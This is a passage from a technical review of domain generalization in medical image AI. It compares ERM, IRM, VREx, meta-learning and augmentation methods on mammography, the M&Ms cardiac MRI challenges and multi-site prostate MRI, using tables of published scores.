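|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | ERM | 0.785 | 0.524 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| ResNet34 | IRM, zero penalty | 0.788 | 0.630 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
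| ResNet34 | IRM | 0.460 | 0.391 | 0.436 | 0.495 |
| ResNet34 | VREx | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | ERM | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | IRM, zero penalty | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.669 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | IRM | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.709 | 0.580 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | VREx | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.596 |

ERM has the highest AUROC in both unseen countries with both networks. Changing the network raised its AUROC by 9 points in Egypt and 6 in Sweden, while changing the training method only lowered it. AUROC is more reliable than accuracy here because cancer is so rare in the Swedish set. IRM on ResNet34 had the highest accuracy of the eight models there, 99.0%, but its AUROC was slightly below chance.

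The zero-penalty baseline is in principle ERM with each collection weighted equally, yet it scores 3 to 12 points lower than standard ERM in the unseen countries. Vo and colleagues describe only standard ERM as fully optimized and report no repeated runs, so the gap may come from the weighting, the tuning or chance. VREx scores higher than the zero-penalty baseline in both countries on ResNet34 and lower in both on ConvNeXt-tiny, and the average difference is close to zero. Testing VREx against only this baseline on ResNet34 could therefore have made it look successful.

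IRM is clearly worse than either baseline. But it also does badly on the American collections, with some scores below 0.5 using ResNet34, so it failed to learn the task. Vo and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimization. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how IRM performs when it trains properly. An earlier study, *Domain Invariant Model with Graph Convolutional Network for Mammogram Classification* (2022), trained on three hospitals, tested on a fourth, and found some improvement from IRM over ERM. That study used cropped images of lesions, which may be easier to train on than whole mammograms.

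Vo and colleagues conclude that developers should maximize the variety of countries in their training data instead of relying on invariance methods. Their experiment supports the advice against relying on invariance methods, but not the advice to maximize variety. Every model trained on the same five collections, and without a model trained only on American data, the experiment can't show what the Portuguese and Cypriot mammograms added. The European share may also be small, as INbreast, one of the Portuguese collections, has only 115 cases. The X-ray results of Yao and colleagues, who at least compared one source with five, are better evidence for variety.

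Developers who can't obtain data from more hospitals can instead change how they train their models. In *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) trained mass-detection models on images from one maker's scanners in the British screening programme. They tested the models on three other makers' scanners in the same programme and on two Portuguese collections. During training, they standardized the brightness scale of the images and used augmentation, much as pathology developers do with stain. This beat fine-tuning on images from the new domain in four of the five tests. But those domains had only 45 to 208 patients each, and a hospital with thousands of labelled mammograms might well do better by fine-tuning.

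## The M&Ms challenges: outlining the heart on unfamiliar MRI scanners

In 2020, 14 research teams trained models to outline the heart on MRI scans from two manufacturers' machines, and the organisers of the M&Ms challenge tested the models on scans from four manufacturers. The winning model did almost as well on scans from Canon machines, which were absent from its training data, as on scans from familiar ones. But so did a plain network that the organisers trained without augmentation. The two models differed more on scans from GE machines, and the winning team's experiments are better evidence of the reasons than the ranking is.

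### Labelling pixels without a fixed brightness scale

Segmentation means giving every pixel of an image a label. In M&Ms the labels are the cavity of the left ventricle, the cavity of the right ventricle, the muscle around the left ventricle, and background. Doctors use the outlines to calculate how much blood the heart pumps, and drawing them by hand is slow. The main score is the Dice score, which compares the pixels $P$ that a model gives some label with the pixels $G$ that an expert gave it:

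$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

The same boundary error lowers the score more on a thin structure. If the left cavity is a circle with a radius of 20 mm and the muscle around it is 8 mm thick, a model that draws both edges of the muscle 1 mm too far out scores 0.95 on the cavity but only 0.875 on the muscle.

CT scans use a physical scale on which water is always zero, but MRI has no such scale. The value of an MRI pixel is the strength of a radio signal from the tissue after the scanner has amplified and rescaled it. This value depends on the magnet, the receiving coils, the pulse timing and the manufacturer's software, so the same patient's heart can have different pixel values on two machines.

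Most teams began by standardizing each scan, for example by subtracting its mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If one scanner's values are $ax + b$ where another's are $x$, with $a$ positive, this removes the difference completely. It doesn't correct differences in noise, sharpness or the relative brightness of blood and muscle. *Domain-Adversarial Learning for Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor, and Multi-Disease Cardiac MR Image Segmentation* (Scannell, Chiribiri and Veta, 2020) adds that hospitals plan their scans differently, so the heart is not always in the same part of the image.

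### Six hospitals and four makers

*Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra and colleagues, 2021) describes the 375 scans in the challenge. The table leaves out 40 validation scans, ten from each scanner maker.

| Maker | Hospital | Training scans | Test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Vall d'Hebron, Barcelona | 75 | 16 |
| Siemens | McGill, Montreal | 0 | 24 |
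| Philips | Sagrada Familia, Barcelona | 50 | 19 |
| Philips | Hamburg-Eppendorf, Hamburg | 25 | 21 |
| GE | Dexeus, Barcelona | 25, without outlines | 40 |
| Canon | Creu Blanca, Barcelona | 0 | 40 |

A clinician at each hospital outlined its scans, and four researchers then revised all the outlines under one set of rules. Labelling practice should therefore differ little between hospitals, as in Camelyon17-WILDS.

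The challenge departs from strict domain generalization in two ways. Teams could train on the unlabelled GE scans, so results on GE scans are partly a test of domain adaptation. They could also submit models up to seven times for scoring on the validation scans, which included Canon scans from the test hospital. In DomainBed's terms, this would be test-domain validation. The rules did forbid outside data and pretrained networks.

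For the final ranking, the organisers used four measures of overlap and distance between outlines for each of the three structures. GE and Canon scans each counted for a third of every measure, and Siemens and Philips scans for a sixth each. The organisers rescaled each measure so that the best team scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged the rescaled scores.

### A small drop on Canon and a larger one on GE

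The winning entry came from the German Cancer Research Center. The table compares its Dice scores with those of the organisers' plain U-Net, a standard segmentation network that compresses an image to find its broad structure, then expands it to label each pixel.

| Structure | Model | Siemens | Philips | GE | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cavity | Winner | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
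| Left cavity | Plain U-Net | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Muscle | Winner | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Muscle | Plain U-Net | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.790 | 0.813 |
| Right cavity | Winner | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| Right cavity | Plain U-Net | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.800 | 0.870 |

The winner's scores on Canon scanners were lower than its average on Siemens and Philips by 0.010 for the left cavity, 0.029 for the muscle and 0.006 for the right cavity. If its scores varied between patients as much as the runner-up's did, only the drop for the muscle is clearly larger than chance would explain.

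Averaged over the three structures, the winner scored 1.5 points lower on Canon scans than on scans from the familiar makers, and the plain U-Net scored 1.1 points lower. The winner led the U-Net by 1.7 points on Canon and by 2.1 on the familiar makers, so its lead on Canon reflects better outlines in general, not greater robustness. On GE scans, the winner again dropped 1.5 points, while the U-Net dropped 5.2. The winning team had not trained on the unlabelled GE scans, so something else in its method made the model less sensitive to the change of scanner.

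These drops somewhat understate the effect of changing hospitals. More than half of the Siemens test scans came from Montreal, which supplied no training data, so the score for familiar scanner makers already includes scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

### How much came from nnU-Net and augmentation

The top three teams all used nnU-Net, a toolkit that examines a dataset and automatically chooses U-Net settings for it, such as the image resolution and the number of layers. They also augmented the training images by varying brightness, contrast or noise. Campello and colleagues credit augmentation with much of the improvement on new scanners.

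nnU-Net alone did not bring the improvement. The organisers also trained a single two-dimensional nnU-Net with nearly standard settings. It beat the plain U-Net by 2.6 points on GE but scored 0.3 points lower on Canon and on the familiar makers. The winner differed from this second baseline in its stronger augmentation, in combining ten networks, and in the type of normalization layer.

Full, Isensee and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*, tested some of these changes separately. A normalization layer rescales the features inside a network:

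$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Instance normalization, nnU-Net's default, computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from one image. Batch normalization computes them from a batch of images during training, and normally uses stored averages afterward. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Full and colleagues, the winning team, trained models on 60 patients scanned on Philips machines, tested them on 15 scanned on Siemens machines, and got these Dice scores.

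| Network | Augmentation | Instance normalization | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Default | 0.629 | 0.805 |
| 2D | Heavy | 0.581 | 0.846 |
| 3D | Default | 0.567 | 0.620 |
| 3D | Heavy | 0.553 | 0.796 |

Heavy augmentation improved the models with batch normalization, by 4 points in two dimensions and 18 in three, but made those with instance normalization slightly worse. Switching from instance to batch normalization alone gained 18 points in the two-dimensional network. Augmentation therefore explains only part of the winner's robustness. Batch normalization's advantage is surprising, because instance normalization treats each image separately and should remove more of the scanner's influence. With 15 test patients, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but batch normalization did better in all four comparisons.

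The direction of transfer mattered as much as the method. Models trained on Siemens scans scored 0.85 to 0.88 on Philips scans under every setting, and Full and colleagues say they can't explain the difference. The organisers had seen a similar pattern in a trial before the challenge, where models trained on Siemens scans worked relatively well on other makers' scans and models trained on Philips scans did badly. They then put both makers in the training set. Training on Philips scans alone would probably have led to a far larger drop in performance.

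Adding a few local patients to the training set again worked well in place of a better method. When Full and colleagues added Siemens patients to a Philips training set, the performance gap disappeared after about 15 patients. Models trained on both makers' scans scored about as well on each maker as models trained on that maker alone. With chest X-rays, where a network could use the hospital to guess the diagnosis, adding a second hospital often hurt performance on some patients. Recognising the hospital is much less helpful for outlining a ventricle.

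The runner-up's additions brought smaller gains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised Cardiac Image Segmentation via Label Propagation and Style Transfer*, used the fact that clinicians had outlined only two moments of each heartbeat, when the heart is fullest and when it is most contracted. Software warped these two images to fit the moments in between and carried the outlines along, which gave the network more training examples. The team also matched the makers' brightness distributions. If a fraction $S(x)$ of one maker's pixels are darker than $x$, histogram matching replaces $x$ with

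$$x' = T^{-1}(S(x))$$

where $T$ is the same cumulative distribution for the reference scans. On the validation scans, the two steps together raised the average Dice score by 1.5 points on GE, 0.8 on Canon and less than 0.5 on the familiar makers. This is the pattern one would hope for, but each figure rests on ten patients. The runner-up used a single network and finished only about 0.6 points behind the winner's ten in weighted Dice score, so combining networks probably contributed little.

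### Adversarial training and style transfer

Three teams used a classifier that predicts the scanner's manufacturer. The teams in sixth and tenth place trained their networks, as in DANN, to produce features from which the classifier could not identify the manufacturer. The team in fourth place altered the training images until the classifier failed. Other teams generated images in new styles. The table shows the published Dice scores averaged over the three structures.

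| Entry | Approach to new scanners | Siemens and Philips | GE | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | nnU-Net, heavy augmentation, batch normalization | 0.891 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| 2nd | nnU-Net, histogram matching, extra outlines | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.867 |
| 4th | Images altered to hide the maker | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| 5th | Synthetic images from a generative network | 0.876 | 0.842 | 0.868 |
| 6th | Adversarial features | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.849 |
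| 10th | Adversarial features | 0.853 | 0.802 | 0.846 |
| 14th | Random style transfer | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.377 |
| Organisers | Plain U-Net, no augmentation | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.859 |
| Organisers | nnU-Net, single 2D network | 0.867 | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The tenth-placed entry, by Scannell and colleagues, shows how a weak baseline can make a method look good. They trained the same network with and without an adversarial step. On ten Canon validation scans, the step raised the Dice score from 0.68 to 0.89 for the left cavity and from 0.70 to 0.86 for the right. But on the 40 Canon test scans, the organisers' plain U-Net did slightly better than the adversarial network, so most of the improvement made up for a baseline that was unusually poor on new scanners.

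The last-placed entry, *Random Style Transfer based Domain Generalization Networks Integrating Shape and Spatial Information* (Li, Zimmer and colleagues, 2020), is a more extreme case. The team trained a network to redraw scans in randomly chosen styles while learning to outline the heart. This raised the left-cavity score on the Canon validation scans from 0.241 to 0.425. The plain U-Net scored 0.894 on the Canon test scans.

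### What a ranking can and cannot show

Campello and colleagues conclude that domain adaptation did no better than nnU-Net with strong augmentation. This matches the ranking, but no team added adversarial training to nnU-Net, so the challenge did not test whether doing so would improve it. The teams in fourth and sixth place used other versions of the U-Net and did not augment brightness or contrast, yet they still beat both baselines overall. Their methods may have helped, or they may just have trained their networks well. Campello and colleagues note that the choice of network may have affected the result. They also found that the top seven teams scored close together, and that many of the differences from the winner were not statistically significant.

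The challenge provides better evidence about complete systems than about individual methods. Seven of the 14 entries scored below the organisers' baselines, which shows that an elaborate method does little to make up for poor training. The results also show that a model can outline hearts well at an unfamiliar hospital without any invariance penalty. No entry used meta-learning, which researchers have tested on prostate MRI.

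The hospitals are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. All the GE scans come from one hospital and all the Canon scans from another, so nobody can separate the effect of the maker from that of the hospital. Siemens scans come from two hospitals, and models did worse on those from Montreal. Campello and colleagues point to the scanner's magnet there, which was twice as strong, and to the lack of training data from that hospital. Disease may also have contributed. About half of Montreal's 29 patients had conditions listed only as "other", a category with no patients at Vall d'Hebron, and models generally did worse on less common diseases.

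Later researchers may be unable to examine this comparison further. *Deformable Image Registration for Self-supervised Cardiac Phase Detection* (2025) describes the dataset as 345 scans from five hospitals in Spain and Germany, which suggests the version in use leaves out Montreal.

### M&Ms-2 and later challenges

The 2021 challenge, M&Ms-2, held out diseases instead of hospitals. *Deep Learning Segmentation of the Right Ventricle in Cardiac MRI* (Martín-Isla, Campello and colleagues, 2023) describes 360 patients from three Barcelona hospitals, scanned on nine scanner models from three manufacturers. Each patient's images included a stack of cross-sections and a lengthwise view of the heart. The 160 training patients were healthy or had one of five conditions. The test set added two more conditions, an enlarged right ventricle and a leaking valve between the right chambers.

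The top six of the 15 teams used nnU-Net. The third-placed team kept nnU-Net's default configuration and had the highest Dice scores on the cross-sections, 0.940 for the full heart and 0.914 for the contracted heart. Average scores for the top five teams varied little between scanners, but this doesn't show how well the models would work on unseen machines, because the training data covered a similar range of scanners. Models tended to do worse on the two new diseases, and some of the differences were statistically significant when the heart was full.

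M&Ms-2 also shows that a ranking depends on the measure. Doctors mainly want the ejection fraction, the share of blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{contracted}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

The winner's estimate was wrong by at least 10 percentage points for 19 of the 160 test patients. The ninth-place team, which combined the two views in one network, made errors that large for 12 patients, the fewest of any entry.

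The M&Ms and M&Ms-2 datasets share patients, so M&Ms-2 is not an independent test for models trained on the original M&Ms data. *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* reports that merging the two datasets and removing duplicates left 543 scans, although the challenges used 735 in total.

Recent cardiac challenges have rarely tested segmentation at unseen hospitals. *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026) gathered scans of heart-attack damage from 16 hospitals and found similar accuracy on two types of MRI sequence, but both types were in the training data. According to *SDUM* (2025), the 300 test cases in CMRxRecon2025 come from the five training centres and more than five others. Its task, however, is to reconstruct images from incomplete scanner data, not to segment the heart.

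## Prostate MRI from several sites: meta-learning against heavy augmentation

Researchers have tested meta-learning, which no team in the M&Ms challenge used, on 116 prostate MRI scans from six hospitals. In a 2020 comparison on these scans, meta-learning alone and heavy augmentation alone each raised the average Dice score at unseen hospitals by 0.7 points over ERM. Adding two losses that favour a plausible prostate outline improved meta-learning by another 1.4 points. Augmentation helped far more, by about 19 points, in an experiment with only 26 training scans from one source. The best recent method beats ERM with heavy augmentation by less than two points, except when training scans are very scarce.

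### Six hospitals from three public datasets

The models outline the whole prostate on T2-weighted MRI, a common type of scan on which fluid looks bright. In *Shape-aware Meta-learning for Generalizing Prostate MRI Segmentation to Unseen Domains*, Liu, Dou and Heng (2020) separated the scans from three public datasets by hospital.

| Site | Hospital | Scans | Magnet (tesla) | Endorectal coil | Maker | Slice thickness |
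|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Radboud, Nijmegen | 30 | 3 | No | Siemens | 3.6–4 mm |
| B | Boston Medical Center | 30 | 1.5 | Yes | Philips | 3 mm |
| C | University hospital, Dijon | 19 | 3 | No | Siemens | 1.25 mm |
| D | University College London | 13 | 1.5 and 3 | No | Siemens | 3–3.6 mm |
| E | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 12 | 3 | Yes | GE | 2.2–3 mm |
| F | Haukeland, Bergen | 12 | 1.5 | Yes | Siemens | 3.6 mm |

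An endorectal coil is an antenna placed in the rectum, next to the prostate. It picks up a stronger signal, but it makes nearby tissue look much brighter and presses the prostate out of shape. The sites therefore differ in the shape of the prostate as well as in brightness, which already varies between MRI scanners. The prostate outlines come from three datasets, and Liu and colleagues don't describe revising them under common rules, which the M&Ms organisers did with theirs. Part of any drop in performance at a new site could come from a different way of drawing the boundary.

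Researchers usually train a model on five sites, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each site has been the test site. Liu and colleagues first cut every scan down to the slices that contain prostate, so the model never has to work out which slices show the gland. A hospital using the model would need a person or another program to select the slices first.

### Meta-learning with two shape losses

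Liu and colleagues call their method shape-aware meta-learning (SAML). It uses the same kind of trial step as MLDG. At each step, the algorithm randomly picks two training sites to learn from, $D_{tr}$, and a third, $D_{te}$, to stand in for the unseen hospital. The inner step updates the parameters on the first two sites with a segmentation loss based on the Dice score:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{seg}}(D_{tr};\theta)$$

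The outer step applies the updated network to the stand-in site and adds two shape terms to the loss:

$$L_{\text{meta}} = L_{\text{seg}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{compact}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The real update then changes the original parameters $\theta$ to lower the inner and outer losses together.

The compactness term penalizes ragged or incomplete outlines. For a predicted region with perimeter $P$ and area $A$, it is

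$$L_{\text{compact}} = \frac{P^2}{4\pi A}$$

A circle scores 1, the lowest possible value. If the network finds only half of a round gland, the half-disc scores 1.34. Liu and colleagues apply this term only to the stand-in site, because they want predicted shapes to stay compact when the hospital changes. Like stain jitter in pathology, the term relies on expert knowledge, here that prostates are compact at every hospital.

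The smoothness term averages the network's internal features for each image along the edge of the prostate and, separately, over the background just outside it. The loss pulls edge features from different images together, does the same for background features, and pushes the two kinds apart. Because the images come from all the training sites, this resembles an invariance penalty. Unlike CORAL, it matches each kind of tissue separately, so it does not force edge and background features to be similar.

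The next table gives Dice scores as percentages, so 85.5 corresponds to 0.855. LatReg is an invariance method that regularizes the network's features, and MASF is an earlier meta-learning method. "Local training" means cross-validation within the test site.

| Training | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 86.3 |
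| ERM on the other five sites | 87.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| LatReg | 88.2 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| BigAug (heavy augmentation) | 88.6 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MASF | 88.7 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Meta-learning, no shape terms | 88.6 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Meta-learning and compactness | 89.1 | 87.1 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
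| Meta-learning and smoothness | 89.3 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| SAML (both shape terms) | 89.7 | 87.5 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 |

SAML beats ERM by 2.15 points, and by 0.6 mm in the average distance between predicted and true boundaries. Meta-learning alone accounts for 0.7 of the 2.15 points, and the shape terms add the other 1.4. Liu and colleagues did not test the shape terms without meta-learning, although either term could be added to ERM, since neither needs a trial step. If adding both to ERM gained two points, the meta-learning step would contribute almost nothing.

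The gain from plain meta-learning is at least consistent, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 points across all six sites. On chest X-rays, MLDG scored well below ERM with only two training hospitals, so having five here may help.

BigAug performs as well as plain meta-learning on average. Liu and colleagues describe no augmentation for ERM or SAML, and they did not combine BigAug with meta-learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether using both would improve results more than either alone. They also computed batch normalization statistics from the test data, which gives the network some information about the new hospital. If the other methods did not do the same, this explains part of SAML's lead.

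On average, ERM trained at other hospitals scores only 0.8 points below local training, even though Liu and colleagues left some outlying scans out of the local result. At the three smallest sites, with 12 or 13 scans each, outside data worked better than local data. At Dijon, however, a model trained elsewhere loses 5.4 points, and SAML recovers only 1.5 of them.

### BigAug: nine random changes to one hospital's scans

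*Domain adaptation for segmentation of critical structures for prostate cancer therapy* points out that meta-learning has a disadvantage compared with augmentation because it needs several training hospitals, while augmentation can start from one. In *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed the method that later papers call BigAug for training on data from a single hospital.

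The software applies nine changes to each training scan in a fixed order, each with a probability of one half, so about one scan in 500 is left unaltered. Three changes (sharpening, blurring and noise) affect image quality. Another three alter the brightness, the contrast, and the scale and offset of the pixel values. The last three rotate the scan by up to 20 degrees, resize it and deform it, and the outline changes with the image.

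Some of the changes are drastic. To alter contrast, the software raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power between 0.5 and 4.5, so a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.04 to 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 26 prostate scans from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection, and tested it on three other datasets. Two of these, PROMISE12 and NCI-ISBI13, supplied the data for five of the six sites above. The table also includes CycleGAN, which needs images from the new dataset in advance because it redraws them to resemble the training scans.

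| Training | Decathlon (ID) | PROMISE12 | NCI-ISBI13 | ProstateX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 89.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 76.8 |
| Sharpening | 90.6 | 65.5 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Contrast | 91.1 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 86.1 |
| Rotation | 87.4 | 59.0 | 57.9 | 75.1 |
| CycleGAN | – | 74.7 | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| BigAug | 91.3 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

BigAug raises the average score on the three outside datasets from 65 to 84. Sharpening alone raises it to 77, as much as CycleGAN does, while rotation, resizing and deformation each change it by three points or less. Most of the drop on outside data therefore came from differences in how the images looked, not in the position or shape of the gland. On the Decathlon's own scans, BigAug gains less than two points, so testing only on those scans would have shown little reason to use it.

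The baseline is weak, however, because few developers would train on 26 scans with only random cropping. The outside datasets are also not entirely from unseen hospitals. The Decathlon's prostate scans came from Nijmegen, which also supplied ProstateX and half of NCI-ISBI13.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 465 scans from medical centres around the world. These are the averages over the same three test datasets.

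| Training scans | Random cropping only | BigAug |
|---|---|---|
| 26, one source | 65.1 | 84.0 |
| 465, many centres | 87.4 | 89.8 |

BigAug's gain falls from 19 points to 2.4 with more varied training data. This helps explain why it gained only 0.7 points in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the training data already came from five hospitals. Stain jitter similarly helped CLIP less than it helped a network trained from scratch. On ProstateX, the model trained on 465 scans with BigAug scored 91.9, matching the agreement between a novice and an expert radiologist.

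A large dataset from one hospital may reduce the benefit of augmentation too. *Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning to Improve Generalizability* (Sanford et al., 2020) reports that augmenting the data for a pretrained model developed on 648 patients from a single centre gave a gain of only 2.2% across several test datasets. Fine-tuning on data from the test centre worked best, with a Dice score of 91.5.

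### Giving every method the same augmentation

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, ran the comparison that Liu and colleagues left out, though with different methods. They used the same heavy augmentation for ERM and eight alternatives, except nnU-Net, which kept its default augmentation. The heavy augmentation included noise, blurring, sharpening, contrast changes, uneven brightness, lower resolution and geometric changes.

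Their own method, MaskGen, starts from an argument about invariance. Let $X_s$ be features whose link with the label $Y$ is the same at every hospital, and let $X_u$ be the raw image, whose link with the label varies. If the image contains any information that the stable features lack, then at every hospital $e$

$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H(Y \mid X_s)$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty that remains about the label. Discarding the image therefore limits how well a model can do. But a network that receives both inputs may learn to rely on the image alone, because the image works well at the training hospitals.

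MaskGen prevents this by blanking out each input channel with a fixed probability during training. The segmentation network receives the image along with the stable features, which a frozen network called anatomix, trained entirely on synthetic images, computes for each point in the scan. Since the image is sometimes missing, the segmentation network has to learn to use the stable features too. Diaz and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that training cannot settle on a solution that ignores these features.

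The inequality compares the best possible models for each hospital separately, so it does not guarantee better results at an unseen hospital. In the stain example, shape is right 75% of the time at every hospital. The best rule at hospital A follows colour, the best rule at the held-out hospital follows the opposite of colour, and each is right 90% of the time at its own hospital. Both beat shape, consistent with the inequality, but the rule from A is right only 10% of the time at the held-out hospital. Experiments are needed to determine whether one fixed model gains from using both inputs.

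For prostate MRI, Diaz and colleagues divided the 116 scans by site into 49 for training, 25 for validation and 42 for testing. Given the number of scans per site, the training set must consist of Dijon and one of the two sites with 30 scans. They also repeated the experiment with only five training scans. The table gives Dice scores at the test sites, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | 49 training scans | 5 training scans |
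|---|---|---|
| MaskGen | 84.7 (0.5) | 64.2 (4.4) |
| GIN+IPA | 84.1 (0.6) | 27.9 (5.1) |
| CutOut | 84.0 (0.6) | 40.8 (4.5) |
| DSBN | 83.4 (0.6) | 44.1 (5.2) |
| RSC | 83.4 (0.6) | 28.5 (5.2) |
| ERM | 83.0 (0.7) | 27.8 (5.0) |
| MixUp | 82.5 (0.7) | 53.2 (3.4) |
| MixStyle | 82.3 (0.7) | 25.0 (5.1) |
| GIN | 82.1 (0.8) | 20.3 (4.3) |
| nnU-Net, default augmentation | 71.6 (3.6) | – |

With 49 scans, the nine methods that share the same augmentation score within 2.6 points of one another. MaskGen leads ERM by 1.7 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, and three of the alternatives score below ERM. MaskGen's lead over GIN+IPA and CutOut is too small to distinguish from noise. GIN passes images through small random networks, IPA adds further random brightness changes, and CutOut blanks out a block of the scan.

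ERM's lead over nnU-Net is much larger, at 11 points. Diaz and colleagues attribute nnU-Net's weaker results to its milder augmentation, but the networks differ in other ways. Their network uses batch normalization, which scored 18 points higher than nnU-Net's default normalization in one of the M&Ms winners' experiments.

Much of MaskGen's small lead may come from pretraining. When Diaz and colleagues simply fine-tuned anatomix on the training scans, it scored 84.2, half a point below MaskGen. On the validation sites, the anatomix features alone scored 83.7, the features and image together 84.5, and the two with masking 87.2, which supports their argument. With features from another pretrained network, nnInteractive, the same three scores were 87.8, 87.6 and 88.1, so adding the image made almost no difference. However, nnInteractive was trained on many real scans, possibly including some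 of these.

The choice of method matters much more with five training scans, where MaskGen beats ERM by 36 points and MixUp, the next best, by 11. MixUp scored below ERM with 49 scans, so the ranking of methods changes with the number of training scans. The five-scan results also depend on which scans were in the training set. With the masking rate chosen for prostate, MaskGen scored 82.5 at the validation sites and 64.2 at the test sites, so the validation score was a poor predictor of performance at other hospitals.

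None of the methods in this comparison was meta-learning. Diaz and colleagues considered only methods that work without hospital labels, which excludes SAML.

### Comparison with a model trained at the target site

Random augmentation usually changes the whole image in the same way, so two tissues that look alike before the change still look alike after it. On another scanner they may differ. Thaler, Urschler and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, therefore change each labelled region separately:

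$$x' = \sum_c m_c \odot g(x, \theta_c)$$

Here $m_c$ marks the pixels with label $c$, such as prostate or background, and $g$ is a small network whose weights $\theta_c$ are drawn at random for each image. The masks fade into each other at the edges. In an ablation on abdominal scans, sharp masks left visible seams that revealed the outline, and the MRI score after training on CT fell from 88.1 to 65.3.

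At the new hospital, the software also adjusts each scan so that its brightness distribution matches that of the average training scan. The M&Ms runner-up used the same kind of histogram matching on its training images. Because the software adjusts the new scan instead, the developer needs no images from the hospital in advance.

When trained on Nijmegen's scans alone, Thaler and colleagues' method averages 89.6 at the other five sites, while BigAug averages 77.0. But they copied the BigAug score from another paper, so the two models differ in network and image preparation as well as augmentation. Such differences can have a large effect, as with HSD, another method in the same table, which scored 82.0 with a convolutional network and 87.8 with a transformer. Thaler and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on abdominal and heart scans but not on the prostate, so it is unknown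 how much of the 12.6-point lead comes from the new augmentation.

Their comparison with local training is more informative, because they ran both sets of experiments themselves. For each site, they trained one model on 90% of its scans and tested it on the rest. They then tested models from each of the other five sites on the same test scans and averaged the scores.

| Test site | Test scans | Trained at the site | Trained at one other site | Gap |
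|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90.8 | 91.2 | −0.4 |
| B | 3 | 93.0 | 89.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 2 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
| D | 2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| E | 2 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| F | 2 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 1.8 |

At four of the six sites, a model from another hospital comes within two points of the local one. But the local models were trained with only conventional augmentation and might have scored higher with the new kind. Some also had as few as ten training scans.

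Dijon again has the largest gap. Thaler and colleagues point to differences in coils and scanners and to the high rate of prostate cancer among its patients. The training site also matters, since the scores at Dijon of the five models trained elsewhere had a standard deviation of 11.3 points. The Nijmegen model scored 89.7 across all 19 Dijon scans, so models from some other sites must have scored much lower.

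Differences in how annotators outline organs can also cause a gap. In the same paper's abdominal experiments, models trained on one MRI dataset scored 9.5 points below local models on a set of CT scans, while those trained on another MRI dataset scored 2.7 points below. The annotators of the first dataset counted the renal pelvis, the funnel that collects urine, as part of the kidney.

### Small gains on 116 scans

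Among the gains in these papers, MaskGen's 1.7 points hold up best against a heavily augmented baseline. It is unknown whether meta-learning would improve on such a baseline, because SAML's advantage is over an ERM model with no described augmentation. A fair test would add BigAug to ERM, to ERM with the shape terms, and to SAML, and run each combination several times.

Even with that test, it would be hard to separate the methods on this collection. The standard error in Diaz and colleagues' experiment suggests that ERM's Dice score has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points between scans. The standard error would then be 1.3 points for an average over the 12 scans from Bergen and about 0.5 points for an average over all six sites. Comparing methods on the same scans removes some of this noise, so the 0.7-point gain from plain meta-learning could still be real. But Liu and colleagues report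 one score per site with no repeated runs. Thaler and colleagues trained each model three times, but they measured the gaps at individual sites on two or three patients.

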